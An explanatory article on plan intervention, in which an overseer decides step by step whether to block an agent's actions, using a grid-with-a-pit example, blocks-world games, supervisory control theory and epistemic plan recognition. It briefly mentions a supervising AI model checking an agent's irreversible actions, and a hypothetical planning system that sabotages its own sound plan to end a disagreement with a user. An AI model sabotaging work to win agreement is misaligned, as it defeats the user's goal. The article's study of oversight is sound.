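# Intervention on an Agent's Plan by an Observer with Wider Knowledge of Goals

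## What does it mean to oversee a plan with wider knowledge of goals?

Plan intervention is the problem of deciding, while someone else carries out a plan, whether to let the next step go ahead or to step in. It comes up when the person acting has a plan that makes sense given what they believe, but is missing relevant information. For example, a driver might take the quickest road without knowing that part of it is damaged, or an office worker reading email might click a link to a forged login page. Someone who knew about the road or the link could help, but only by speaking up at the right step, since a driver who hears a warning at every junction will soon stop listening.

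The agent carries out the plan, and the overseer watches. The agent is trying to reach a desirable goal, which the literature writes as d. There is also an undesirable state to avoid, written u. *Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) formalizes the problem so that the overseer knows both d and u, while the agent knows only d. The agent presents its actions one at a time, and the overseer decides whether to accept each one or intervene by holding it up. The overseer takes no actions of its own in this model.

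### States, actions, plans and goals

The exact form comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that work out sequences of actions. A planning model describes the world as a set of facts, and a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action's preconditions are the facts that must be true before it can happen, its add effects are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects are the facts it makes false. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) proposed this way of describing actions for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had to find its way around and push boxes.

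Take an agent standing on a square called W1 who wants to move to the next square, X1. The precondition is "at W1", the add effect is "at X1" and the delete effect is "at W1". In symbols, if s is the current state and a the action, the next state s′ is

s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

which means: strike out the deleted facts, then write in the added ones. Other actions change more at once. Weerawardhana (2021), in *Helping Humans and Agents Avoid Undesirable Consequences with Models of Intervention*, a doctoral dissertation, works through the lifting of a toy block B off a block A. The hand must be empty, B must sit on A and nothing may sit on B. Afterwards the hand holds B and the top of A is clear, while the three facts that made the action possible no longer hold.

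Nilsson and Fikes had their program list only what each action changes and assume that everything else stays as it was. An earlier problem solver by Green needed separate axioms stating everything that each action leaves unchanged. After every move of the robot, that program might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been.

A plan is a sequence of actions, each of which is possible when its turn comes, and a goal is a set of facts. The plan reaches the goal if those facts are true in the state where the plan ends. Applying an action to the list of facts is different from performing it, a distinction Nilsson and Fikes asked their readers to keep in mind. Anyone who has the model can therefore work out where a plan leads before its first step is performed, which gives an overseer a chance to intervene.

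Weerawardhana lists eight restrictive assumptions behind this classical kind of planning. Three matter a good deal here: every action has exactly one outcome, which makes the model deterministic; nothing changes unless someone acts; and the planner can see the whole state. Most real workplaces break all three, but these assumptions isolate the thing under study. In such a world nobody slips or meets a surprise that was not there at the start, so if the agent comes to harm, the cause is something it did not know.

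Weerawardhana and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state, but it can still fail to recognise the danger because they keep the parties' views of the problem separate. The agent plans towards d within its own model, which can be complete and correct as far as it goes. The overseer has wider knowledge of goals because it considers both d and u, where u is a goal to avoid, a set of facts that should never come true. One could equally describe the agent as falsely believing that the dangerous state is safe, and Weerawardhana and colleagues note this similarity themselves. The choice of description matters little on a small grid, but it matters more once the overseer's own beliefs are in doubt.

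### The walk from W1 to Z3

In an example adapted from the 2022 paper, the floor is a grid with columns W, X, Y and Z and rows 1, 2 and 3. The agent starts at W1 and wants to reach Z3, moving one square at a time along a row or a column. There is a pit at Y3, next to the destination, that the agent cannot see. In the notation above, d is "at Z3" and u is "at Y3".

Weerawardhana and colleagues compare three paths of equal length, two of which cross the pit. On the full grid, six of the ten shortest routes cross it, by this reference's own count rather than the paper's. A shortest route takes five moves, three across and two up, which can be made in ten different orders. To cross the pit, the agent must first reach Y3, which takes two moves across and two up in any of six orders, and then make the last move across.

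We can do the same count from any other square. The table below maps the floor, with row 1 at the bottom. Each entry gives the number of remaining shortest routes from that square that cross the pit, out of the total.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | pit | destination |
| **Row 2** | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| **Row 1** | 6 of 10 (start) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

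All ten routes look the same to the agent because each takes five moves and ends at Z3. It has no reason to prefer the four safe routes, so even if it plans flawlessly, it could choose an unsafe one more often than not.

The map may look more reassuring to the overseer than it is. Suppose an agent walks through W1, X1, Y1 and Y2, then into the pit at Y3. The share of remaining shortest routes that cross the pit starts at 6/10, falls to 1/2 at X1 and 1/3 at Y1, then rises back to 1/2 at Y2. After two steps, this agent looked safer than it had at the start. If an agent instead goes up from X1 to X2, the share rises to 2/3, and if it goes up again to X3, every remaining shortest route crosses the pit. It can still avoid the pit by going back down to X2 and then through Y2 and Z2, which takes two extra moves, but an agent that sees no pit has no reason to do so.

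These shares would be probabilities if the agent were equally likely to pick any of the ten routes before setting out. That agent would fall into the pit 60% of the time. An agent that instead tossed a coin wherever two shortest routes split would fall in 11 times out of 16, or about 69% of the time. The overseer has the same floor plan in both cases, so even if it knows everything about the pit, it still has to guess how the agent chooses its route.

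In the model, stepping on Y3 does not end the walk. The agent can enter the pit, carry on to Z3 and reach its goal, but Weerawardhana and colleagues still count that route as unsafe. The pit can be thought of as harm that the agent does not notice when it happens, such as a stolen password. The office worker who typed a password into a forged page still got through the morning's email. So checking whether the agent achieved its goal is a poor test of whether it needed help.

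### Who watches whom

The overseer may be a software assistant watching a person or a person watching an AI system. The formal problem has the same structure in both cases.

Weerawardhana's dissertation starts with the first kind. It opens with a newcomer learning a piece of software and a person who receives a phishing email, and it was motivated in part by a study of how people handle computer security at home. The email case shows why the overseer has to choose when to intervene. People need to read their mail, so an overseer that forbids it is useless. The overseer should step in when the user is about to follow the bad link. The dissertation treats software agents the same way, because hidden facts or an adversary can similarly mislead them.

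Some versions add a competitor who wants u to happen. In one of Weerawardhana's examples, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell BAND, while a competitor tries to turn the word into BRAND by adding an R block that the agent cannot recognise. Phishing has a similar structure, except that the attacker only sets up the attack and the victim completes it. The grid example has no competitor, and the pit is part of the environment.

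Human oversight of AI systems has become a practical concern as those systems take on longer jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that nobody can approve every action in a long chain, so it recommends human decisions at set intervention points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. In the grid, by contrast, the overseer rules on every step.

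The overseer can also be a second AI system. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests this in a simulated online shop where an AI agent handles refunds, orders and stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model sees the run so far and the pending action, and must answer "proceed" or "intervene". A run has 17 such checkpoints on average. Like the walker on the grid, the agents make honest mistakes, such as overlooking a memo that changes a delivery date. The supervisor has a harder task than the grid's overseer, because it isn't told how the run will end and must infer any danger from the record.

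### From recognising plans to interrupting them

The idea of helping people by working out their plans is much older than the term "plan intervention". Since the 1970s, researchers have studied plan recognition, the task of inferring from someone's actions what they are trying to achieve and how the actions fit together. Much of the early interest came from work on question-answering programs, because a good answer often depends on why the person is asking.

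Those programs were designed on the assumption that the actor and the observing program had the same beliefs about what actions do. In 1986, Pollack argued in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors* that this assumption fails in just the cases where help matters. Suppose someone plans to find out how a friend, Kathy, is feeling by phoning the hospital and asking for her room, but Kathy has already gone home. The caller still has a plan, because on Pollack's account having a plan depends on what one believes and intends. An observer who knows that Kathy has left can recognise the plan and see that it will fail. Pollack called such plans "ill-formed". Three years later, Konolige and Pollack's *Ascribing Plans to Agents* gave a more general account of how one agent attributes plans to another, again without requiring the observer to think the plan correct.

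This supplied half of what an overseer needs, a way to understand a plan and disagree with it. Timing hardly mattered, because Pollack's demonstration program, SPIRIT, answered questions about computer mail, and people usually ask about something before they do it.

Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, a 1999 conference paper posted online under the later date, added time to plan recognition by treating it as something that happens while the plan is being carried out. They worked at Honeywell on systems to assist people who manage crises in industrial plants, and they also asked what happens to a system's inferences once the system itself starts to act. Suppose an operator takes a step that belongs to two plans, p and q, and may be pursuing either or both. In their example, each plan then has a probability of about 2/3. If the operator next takes a step found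 only in p, then p becomes certain and q drops to 1/3. If the system takes that step for the operator, the probability of p stays at 2/3, because the system's own action isn't evidence of what the operator wants.

In that paper, "intervening" means doing a step for the user. The user's plan is sound and the system blocks nothing, so intervening doesn't depend on the overseer knowing about a hidden danger. The meaning changed in 2021, when Weerawardhana defined the "Intervention Problem" as deciding when to step in to help a user. The 2022 paper then presented "Plan Intervention" as a new computational problem.

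People could disagree about how new this problem was. Weerawardhana and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that used plan recognition to decide when to intervene, including a method by Pozanco and colleagues in which one agent infers another's goal and then blocks the way to it. They argue that theirs is a separate problem because of situations like the grid. Plan recognition would correctly identify the agent's goal there as reaching Z3, but both the safe and unsafe routes lead to Z3. The overseer needs to know whether the agent will still avoid the pit if this next move goes ahead.

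The dissertation also divides the overseer's job into two parts. Intervention recognition is noticing in time that the undesirable state is approaching, and intervention recovery is guiding the agent to its goal by a safe route. The 2022 paper covers recognition and leaves recovery for later work, although the dissertation had already reported a test of recovery in which people received hints for solving Rush Hour, a sliding-vehicle puzzle.

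## How is the decision to intervene defined?

On the grid, the observer must decide whether to intervene before the agent makes each move. Weerawardhana and colleagues define this decision as a function that returns Yes (intervene) or No (let the action go ahead). The right answer depends on what each party knows, so they first give each party its own planning model.

### A separate model for each party

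A model lists the facts a party can recognise and the actions it can reason about. Let F be the facts the agent can recognise and F′ further facts hidden from it. Let A be the agent's actions and A′ the competitor's.

| Party | Facts in its model | Actions in its model | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | F | A | d |
| Competitor | F and F′ | A′ | u |
| Overseer | F and F′ | A and A′ | knows both d and u |

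All three models begin from the same state, and A and A′ share no actions. The overseer's model includes everyone's actions so that the overseer can work out what they might do next.

In an example game, four blocks lettered C, U, P and T lie on a table. The agent wants to build a stack that reads CUP from top to bottom, and it cannot recognise block T. The competitor wants the stack to read CUT and moves only block T. Everything about T belongs to F′.

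If there is no competitor, F′ drops out and the overseer reasons with the agent's own model. The walker on the grid can represent "at Y3" but doesn't know that anything is wrong with being there. The block player knows even less, because its model doesn't contain T at all. Weerawardhana and colleagues treat both as cases of a hidden u. They call a goal unknown to a party that takes no deliberate steps towards it. This definition is rather weak, since it would also cover a walker that knew about the pit and avoided it, so the example has to establish that the walker is actually ignorant.

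### What goes into one decision

At each step the overseer faces a problem with six parts:

I = (D, d, u, H, oᵢ, X)

Suppose the agent has walked from W1 through X1 and Y1 to Y2. D is the planning model, here the floor plan and the legal moves. As before, d is the destination and u is the pit. H is the history, the three moves the overseer has accepted so far. The presented action oᵢ is the agent's intended next move, such as moving up to Y3. X is a set of suffixes, the possible continuations that begin with that action. The function intervene(I) then returns Yes or No.

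If the answer is No, the presented action is added to the history and the state changes accordingly, but if the answer is Yes, the action is not added. The solution to the whole problem is a list of answers, one for each presented action. The episode runs until the agent reaches d.

A planner fills X by searching for continuations that lead to u, and for continuations that lead to both u and d, written "u ∪ d". Weerawardhana and colleagues must mean plans that pass through u on the way to d, because they count the routes across the pit as satisfying u ∪ d. The literal goal would be impossible to reach, since all the facts in a goal must hold at the same moment and nobody can stand on Y3 and Z3 at once.

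### How an action contributes to harm

A direct contributor is an action that brings about u as soon as someone performs it. On the grid, the only direct contributors are the moves onto Y3. In the blocks example, suppose the agent wants to spell TAD and the competitor wants BAD. The agent puts A on D, which both words need. If the competitor then puts B on A, the stack reads BAD, so that move is a direct contributor and the overseer has to act at once. The agent's move helped the competitor, but it did not bring about u by itself.

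An indirect contributor is a sequence of actions that leads to u and d together, with no single alarming step until the end. Weerawardhana and colleagues illustrate it with the CUP game, which goes like this:

1. The agent picks up U.
2. The competitor picks up T.
3. The competitor puts T on P.
4. The agent puts U on top, where it lands on T.
5. The agent picks up C.
6. The agent puts C on U, and the top three blocks read CUT.

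The overseer should answer Yes at steps 3 through 6, which form the indirectly contributing sequence. The danger is less urgent than in the BAD game because u is still three moves away at step 3, though Weerawardhana and colleagues say intervening may already be right.

Some details of this example don't quite fit the definitions. The paper writes step 4 as stacking U on T, but an agent that cannot recognise T could only plan to stack U on P. The finished tower also does not contain CUP, which the paper defines as C on U and U on P, because U sits on T. An agent that cannot see T would presumably read the tower as CUP, much as Pollack's hospital caller had a plan that worked only in the caller's own beliefs. So the sequence reaches "both" goals only if we judge whether the agent reached d by what the agent perceives.

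A suffix is unsafe if it contains a direct contributor or an action from an indirectly contributing sequence. The overseer searches X for unsafe suffixes, and if it finds one, it does not accept the presented action.

This procedure is stricter than it looks, because every suffix in X is unsafe. X holds only continuations that lead to u, with or without d, and each must contain a step that brings about u, which is by definition a direct contributor. Checking whether X contains an unsafe suffix is therefore the same as checking whether X is non-empty, which means checking whether u is still reachable after this action. Safe continuations do not affect the result, although the methods that Weerawardhana and colleagues go on to build do use them.

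### What the definition assumes

The overseer sees every action and the whole state. The agent follows a plan to reach d, which may not be the shortest one. At least one plan that leads through u starts with the same moves as a plan that reaches d, so safe and unsafe routes can look alike early on. A competitor works only with objects hidden from the agent. When the agent and the competitor both have moves to present, the overseer picks at random which to consider first.

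The assumption that the agent does not replan causes the most trouble. Even after a Yes, the agent keeps presenting actions from its original plan. Suppose the overseer stops the walker's move from Y2 to Y3. The walker is still at Y2, but the next action in its plan is the move from Y3 to Z3, which it cannot make from Y2. It never reaches d, so the episode cannot end.

The CUP game has a similar problem. If the overseer stops the competitor from putting T on P, the agent puts its next block on P and goes on to spell CUP safely, so there is nothing left to flag. Yet the overseer is supposed to answer Yes at every later step too. Weerawardhana explains in the dissertation that the agent cannot recognise what the competitor did, so it keeps adding to the dangerous stack. That makes sense only if the competitor's move went ahead despite the flag.

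So a Yes can mean either blocking the action or raising an alert while the action goes ahead. The formal definition describes a block, but the worked example needs an alert. Weerawardhana and colleagues allow for both, saying at the end of the paper that intervention could be "a block or an alert message". The difference matters a lot for how early the overseer should say Yes.

### Reachable, likely or unavoidable

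When Weerawardhana and colleagues first describe the problem, they say the overseer must flag any action that makes u unavoidable for the agent. Their procedure instead flags any action after which u is reachable. These standards are very different, and a natural one between them would be to flag any action that makes u likely.

The grid shows how much the criteria differ. Assume that the agent is equally likely to take any of the ten shortest routes, and that the overseer knows this but not which route the agent has chosen. There are 16 different moves up or to the right, excluding the step from the pit to the destination. Each criterion depends on how many of the shortest routes from the square where a move ends cross the pit. A move onto the pit is always flagged.

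| Flag a move if, afterwards, the pit lies on | Moves flagged, out of 16 | Safe routes interrupted, out of 4 | First flag on the 6 unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one remaining route (reachable) | 12 | 4 | move 1 on all six |
| more than half of them (likely) | 8 | 2 | move 1 on three, move 2 on two, move 4 on one |
| all of them (unavoidable) | 5 | 0 | move 2 on one, move 3 on two, move 4 on three |

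An overseer that flags every move from which the pit is reachable will flag the first step, whichever way the agent goes. If a flag blocks the move, the agent never leaves W1. If it only raises an alarm, every agent triggers one, and the alarm is false for the 40% who were on a safe route. This reading follows from the paper's written procedure, but it defeats the paper's stated aim of leaving the agent some freedom to pursue d. The problem gets worse if the planner also considers detours, because an agent at Z2 could always turn back towards the pit.

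Flagging only likely harm halves the number of safe routes that the overseer interrupts. The agent can still go along the bottom row to Y1 and from there to the destination, but it may not go up at W1 or X1. The overseer interrupts eight of the ten routes, two of them needlessly. This result is sensitive to the exact threshold. If the threshold is "at least half" instead of "more than half", the overseer also flags the move to X1, since three of the six routes from there cross the pit. Both first moves are then flagged, which leaves the agent where it was under the strictest rule. The result also depends on how the agent picks its route.

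Waiting to intervene until a move would make the pit unavoidable looks best by a wide margin. It produces no false alarms, and no misses, because the overseer judges each move before the agent makes it. The agent also loses no time, because at least one safe shortest route is still open just before its first flagged move. Otherwise, the overseer would have flagged an earlier move. For example, an agent stopped on the way from X2 to X3 can turn right instead and still arrive in five moves.

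The main reason to intervene earlier is that a block on the last step may fail. An alarm at that step leaves no time to react, and an agent first warned at the edge of the pit may already be in motion. According to Weerawardhana's dissertation, an overseer that steps in too late lets the harm happen, while one that steps in too early wastes effort on false leads, teaches people to ignore its warnings, and may give an attacker useful information for the next attempt.

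The meaning of "unavoidable" depends on what we assume the agent will do. If the agent is free to turn round, harm becomes unavoidable only when it moves onto Y3. If it keeps to shortest routes, harm is unavoidable once it reaches W3 or X3. If it has a fixed plan and never replans, as Weerawardhana and colleagues assume, harm is unavoidable from the first move on six of the ten routes, and the overseer's only difficulty is that it doesn't know whether the agent is on one of those six.

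The CUP game shows the same dependence. According to the paper, CUT becomes impossible to avoid once the competitor has put T on P. But the paper also reports that the shortest plan a planner finds for CUP that includes the three moves already made takes ten moves, compared with four from a fresh start. One such plan lifts T off P, puts it aside and then builds CUP. So CUT is avoidable for somebody who can see T, but not for an agent that can't see it and carries on with its plan while the competitor has no wish to help.

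Weerawardhana and colleagues used yet another standard when they tested their methods. They counted a Yes as correct if the presented action was a direct contributor or part of an indirectly contributing sequence. For the grid problems they looked only for direct contributors, so the correct answer was No until the agent was about to step onto the trap. A method that scores well on the grid problems has learned to recognise the last possible moment to intervene. It may still be useful, but its score is little evidence of how well it would give an earlier warning.

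### The least restrictive supervisor

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to supervise systems such as factory lines and communication networks. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys the resulting theory. It describes a system by the strings of events it can produce, such as "part accepted" followed by "machine breakdown". A supervisor watches the events and decides, after each one, which events to disable next. It can disable only controllable events, so it must allow for uncontrollable ones such as breakdowns.

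The supervisor also has a specification, the set of event strings that count as acceptable. It must keep the system within this specification while allowing as much behaviour as possible. Without the second requirement, the supervisor could often meet the specification by disabling every event it can, which Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) call a trivial solution in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*.

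Whether a supervisor can enforce a specification depends on the uncontrollable events. Let K be the set of acceptable strings, K̄ the set of all their beginnings, Σᵤ the uncontrollable events and L everything the system could do without supervision. The condition is

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

which means: if the system is partway through an acceptable string and an uncontrollable event can happen, the result must still be the beginning of an acceptable string. Ramadge and Wonham call such a K controllable. If K fails the test, some part of it may still pass, and any two parts that pass can be merged into a larger one that also passes. There is therefore always a single largest controllable part, and the supervisor that enforces it is the least restrictive one.

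Their example is a five-room maze containing a cat and a mouse. Each door is one-way and reserved for one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut any door except one. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to the rooms where they started. The least restrictive solution leaves both animals free to move first. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit any room from which it can return.

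We can find the least restrictive supervisor for the grid in the same way. If the specification is the four safe shortest routes and the supervisor can stop any move, it needs to disable only W2 to W3, X2 to X3 and Y2 to Y3, which leaves all four safe routes open. These are exactly the moves at which an agent on a shortest route first makes the pit unavoidable, so supervisory control theory leads to the same criterion that looked best in the table.

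Now suppose that the floor slopes at Y2, so that an agent there might slide up into the pit and nobody could stop it. The supervisor must keep the agent away from Y2. X2 becomes useless, because the only other way forward from it leads to X3 and the pit, and W2 becomes useless for the same reason. The supervisor still disables three moves, but they are now the moves up from W1, X1 and Y1. The only safe route left runs along the bottom row to Z1 and then up. Blocking the agent's first step towards W2 would have been overcautious on the level floor, but it is right here. Early intervention is justified when harm is reachable through events that the overseer cannot stop, which is a much narrower condition than harm being reachable at all.

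Weerawardhana and colleagues let their overseer refuse the competitor's moves as well as the agent's, which is a lot of power. A security assistant on a home computer, by contrast, can't stop an attacker from setting up a forged page. If we make the competitor's moves uncontrollable in the BAD game, the agent can no longer safely put A on D, because the competitor might get B onto A before T arrives. But the agent can't spell TAD without putting A on D. The largest controllable part of the specification is then empty, which Ramadge and Wonham allow for. The overseer can then protect the agent only by making it give up its goal.

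One solution is a supervisor that can cause events as well as prevent them. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) analyzes this case and proves that a largest achievable part of the specification still exists. In the BAD game, such a supervisor might get T onto A before the competitor could place B. The overseer in the intervention problem cannot do this, because it can only accept an action or hold it up.

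The comparison is limited because the system in supervisory control theory has no beliefs and doesn't get annoyed, so nothing in the theory corresponds to a warning that people learn to ignore. The basic theory also doesn't use probabilities, so it has no counterpart to "likely". It does guarantee that a best answer exists, a guarantee the intervention problem lacks. But the theory is hard to apply to large systems, because the number of states grows very fast with the number of parts. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, ten machines with five states each have about ten million combined states.

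The guarantee also depends on the supervisor seeing every event. Wonham and colleagues explain that when it cannot see some events, a single least restrictive solution need not exist. For example, suppose that on the grid with a level floor, an overseer can forbid the agent to go up or to go right at each step, but can only count the agent's moves, not see their direction. It has to keep the agent out of the pit while ensuring that every walk it permits can still finish in five moves. It can do this for any one of the four safe routes by dictating each step. It cannot allow two of them, because the permissions needed for any pair would also let some agent reach the pit or get stuck. The overseer therefore has to keep one route and close the other three, and the specification provides no basis for choosing which one to keep.

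## Whose knowledge decides whether a plan is wrong?

The grid example assumes that the overseer is right about the pit. In practice, an overseer that objects to a plan knows only that it disagrees with the agent, and the right response depends on where they differ. The agent may be missing a fact, misjudge what an action does, or never have been given a goal or constraint that matters to the overseer.

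### Facts, effects and goals

Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* gives an example in which a missing fact and a misjudged effect lead to the same failure. Someone wants to keep Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. Tom isn't on the faculty, but he is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to the system manager. If the asker doesn't know Tom's job, the answerer only needs to say that he's the system manager. If the asker knows Tom's job but thinks permissions apply to everybody, the answerer has to explain how permissions work instead. If the asker doesn't know Tom's job and also misunderstands permissions, the answerer has to explain both.

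In a variant of the example, Tom is an auditor, and the university requires auditors to have access to every mail file. The asker knows who Tom is and how permissions work, and the plan will keep him out, but it breaks a rule the asker has never heard of. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) describes this gap in teams, where a new constraint can forbid certain plans but be known to only some teammates.

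The trouble at Y3 could be of any of these kinds. A walker who doesn't know about a pit there lacks a fact. One who sees a board over the pit and expects it to hold is wrong about the effect of stepping on it. The distinction between these two depends partly on how we classify them, since we could also list "the board is weak" as a fact. But suppose Y3 is a bed of seedlings in plain view, and the walker doesn't know that anyone minds people stepping on them. This walker could learn everything about the floor and still take the same route.

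In Weerawardhana and colleagues' example, the agent lacks a fact because it can't see the pit, but their mathematics represents this gap as a difference in goals. When there is no competitor, the overseer differs from the agent only in having u, so the formal problem would fit a walker who doesn't care about Y3 just as well as one who doesn't know about it.

### Ill-formed and incoherent plans

*Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions of disagreements about facts and about the effects of actions. It uses a logic of belief in which Bᵢφ means "agent i believes φ". Beliefs can be nested, so the overseer can have beliefs about what the agent believes. The overseer and the agent also have their own descriptions of every action, because they can disagree about what an action does.

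A plan π achieves a goal G with respect to party i if

progᵢ(Iᵢ, π) ⊨ G

which means: start from what the overseer thinks party i believes, apply the actions of the plan as party i understands them, and check that G follows from the result. The overseer can run this test once with the beliefs it attributes to the agent and once with its own. If the plan achieves G by the agent's beliefs but not by the overseer's, it is ill-formed with respect to G. If it fails by both, it is incoherent with respect to G.

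In the running example, Alice buys a cake to bring to her friend Eve's party and sets off. The overseer knows that the party is at Address1 and that Alice thinks it is at Address2. Her plan is ill-formed because, after carrying it out, she will believe she is at the party and the overseer will believe she isn't. An overseer that wants to help can step in as soon as she turns towards Address2. If Alice bought the cake and then threw it away, her plan would be incoherent with respect to getting the cake to the party, because it would make no sense even from her point of view.

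Both labels depend on which goal the overseer has in mind. Suppose Alice hides the cake in a dark bag on the way. This step is pointless if she only wants to get the cake to the party, but it makes sense if she also wants to surprise Eve. Shvo and colleagues can also express that second goal, as "the cake is at the party and Eve does not believe that it is". An overseer that hasn't thought of a surprise may be puzzled by the bag, even though the plan is good.

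Pollack's earlier idea of incoherence was a little different. In her example, someone wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on their head. The question implies that they believe a headstand will lead to a conversation, and if the listener could simply attribute that belief to them, the plan would be merely ill-formed. But the listener has no idea why anyone would believe such a thing, and Pollack suggests that "Huh?" is a reasonable response. She therefore requires the listener to find a further belief that explains the odd one, such as the hospital caller's belief that Kathy is still a patient. This restriction is useful because without it, an overseer could treat any baffling plan as ill-formed by inventing a false belief for the agent, and then "correct" a mistake the agent never made.

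### When the overseer is wrong about the agent

The overseer does all of this reasoning from its own beliefs about what the agent believes, and these can be wrong. Shvo and colleagues call the overseer's beliefs adequate if a plan achieves a goal under the beliefs the overseer attributes to the agent exactly when the plan achieves that goal under the agent's actual beliefs. This must hold for every goal on the overseer's list of candidates and every plan that fits the actions seen so far.

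They then prove that if the overseer's beliefs are adequate, a plan that the agent can carry out, and that reaches a listed goal by the agent's actual beliefs, never looks incoherent with respect to that goal. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the plan reaches G by the agent's actual beliefs, but the overseer finds it incoherent with respect to G.
2. By the definition of incoherence, the plan fails to reach G by the beliefs the overseer attributes to the agent.
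3. By adequacy, those beliefs and the actual ones agree about whether this plan reaches G. Since it does by the actual ones, it must also do so by the attributed ones.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the plan can't be incoherent.

The proposition is most useful in reverse. If the agent has a plan it believes in and the overseer still can't make sense of it, the overseer is wrong about the agent's beliefs or its goal. For instance, if the overseer falsely believes that Alice knows the right address, her walk towards Address2 looks incoherent. The overseer could clear this up by asking her where the party is.

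The result is weaker than it might seem. A plan "reaches the goal" here if it does so by the agent's own beliefs, so Alice's trip to the wrong house counts. Adequacy also covers only the goals on the overseer's list, so the proposition doesn't apply to Alice's surprise if the surprise isn't listed. Most importantly, adequacy depends on what the overseer believes about the agent, not on what it believes about the world. An overseer that understood Alice perfectly could still have the wrong address itself. It would then call her plan ill-formed, and its correction would send her to the wrong house. Calling a plan "ill-formed" therefore shows only that the overseer disagrees with the agent. Pollack distinguished a plan that really is invalid from one that the observer judges to be invalid, and her system assumed that the observer was right. She thought this reasonable for a program that answers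 questions, but said that more general systems would sometimes have to revise their own beliefs instead.

Shvo and colleagues assumed an all-knowing overseer in most of their experiments, but they also tested what happens when the overseer is wrong about what the agent believes. In this test, Eve needs help and heads for where she thinks Alice is, not knowing that Alice has moved. Bob watches her and tries to work out where she is going. One version of Bob knows that Eve is mistaken, while the other thinks she knows Alice's new location. The researchers ran 20 simulated problems and checked how often Bob gave Eve's true destination the highest probability.

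| Share of Eve's moves that Bob saw | Bob is right about Eve's beliefs | Bob is wrong about Eve's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 15% |

Both versions of Bob know where Alice is, so they differ only in what they believe about Eve. The Bob who is wrong about Eve is likely to conclude that she is coming to him. This is a small test, built around one false belief that matters a great deal. Shvo and colleagues point out that an overseer with inadequate beliefs could do much better or worse depending on what it is missing. Still, the test shows that knowing more about the world is not enough to know what the agent is trying to do.

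### Four combinations

A plan can succeed or fail by each party's beliefs, which gives four cases.

| By the agent's beliefs, as the overseer sees them | By the overseer's beliefs | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | Alice takes the cake to the right house | allow it |
| works | fails | Alice heads for the wrong house (ill-formed) | correct the agent |
| fails | fails | Alice throws the cake away (incoherent) | query the agent |
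| fails | works | Alice, who supposedly has the wrong address, heads for the right house | doubt one's own model of the agent |

Shvo and colleagues recommend the middle two responses. Their 2020 paper has no name for the last case, in which Alice seems to be carrying out a plan she expects to fail. People don't usually do that, so somebody has most likely told her the right address. The overseer should update its picture of what she believes and let her carry on.

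If the agent has rejected a good plan because it thinks the plan won't work, however, the overseer has information to give it. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (2022), cover both this case and the reverse, where the agent trusts a plan that will fail. They first work backwards through a plan to find what must be true at the start for it to succeed. In one example, a rescue worker in a hallway plans to fetch a medical kit from room A. The plan works if the worker is in the hallway and the kit is in room A. The worker believes both, but an assistant knows that the kit is in room B, so the assistant can tell which of the worker's beliefs would make the plan fail.

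The assistant can tell the worker that the kit isn't in room A. If it is a robot, it can also move the kit from room B to room A before the worker gets there. The worker's plan then succeeds, and the worker never learns that anything was wrong. Shvo and colleagues also describe an absurd case in which a user doubts that a planning system's sound plan will work. The system could end the disagreement by sabotaging the plan, because both would then agree that it won't work. Shvo and colleagues therefore restrict which kinds of agreement count, and an overseer likewise shouldn't aim at agreement for its own sake.

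In a study with 40 people recruited online, Shvo and colleagues tested whether telling people the facts is enough to fix their plans. The participants played members of an emergency team and received some false information, for example that a supply tent was at the east end of the base when it was at the west end. None of the 40 had a working plan at first, but all 40 did after a virtual assistant passed on facts picked out by a planner. In a second scenario, the share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5% to 95%. However, the researchers had planted the false beliefs themselves, and everyone had the same goal as the assistant, so the study shows that information works very well when a missing fact is the whole problem. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what actions do, so it wouldn't help the person who thinks that file permissions bind the system manager,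 although the 2020 definitions can describe that case.

### When the overseer has a further goal

None of this catches the walk across the pit, which reaches Z3 by the walker's beliefs and by the overseer's. It belongs in the first row of the table, so an overseer that looked only for ill-formed and incoherent plans would let every walker through. (The CUP game is different, because the agent there misreads the finished tower, which makes its plan ill-formed.)

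We could try to fix this by testing the route against a larger goal, "at Z3 and unhurt". A walker who doesn't know about the pit believes the route achieves this, but the overseer believes it doesn't. The plan is now ill-formed, and the overseer should correct the walker, which seems right.

But if we apply the same repair to the seedlings, the larger goal becomes "at Z3 and the seedlings intact". The walker can see the seedlings and knows what boots do to them, so the route fails to achieve this goal under both sets of beliefs. By the definitions, the plan is incoherent with respect to the larger goal, even though the walker isn't confused and just doesn't have that goal. The recommended response, a query, is still a good first step because it would reveal that the walker doesn't have the goal, but the definitions offer no guidance on what to do next.

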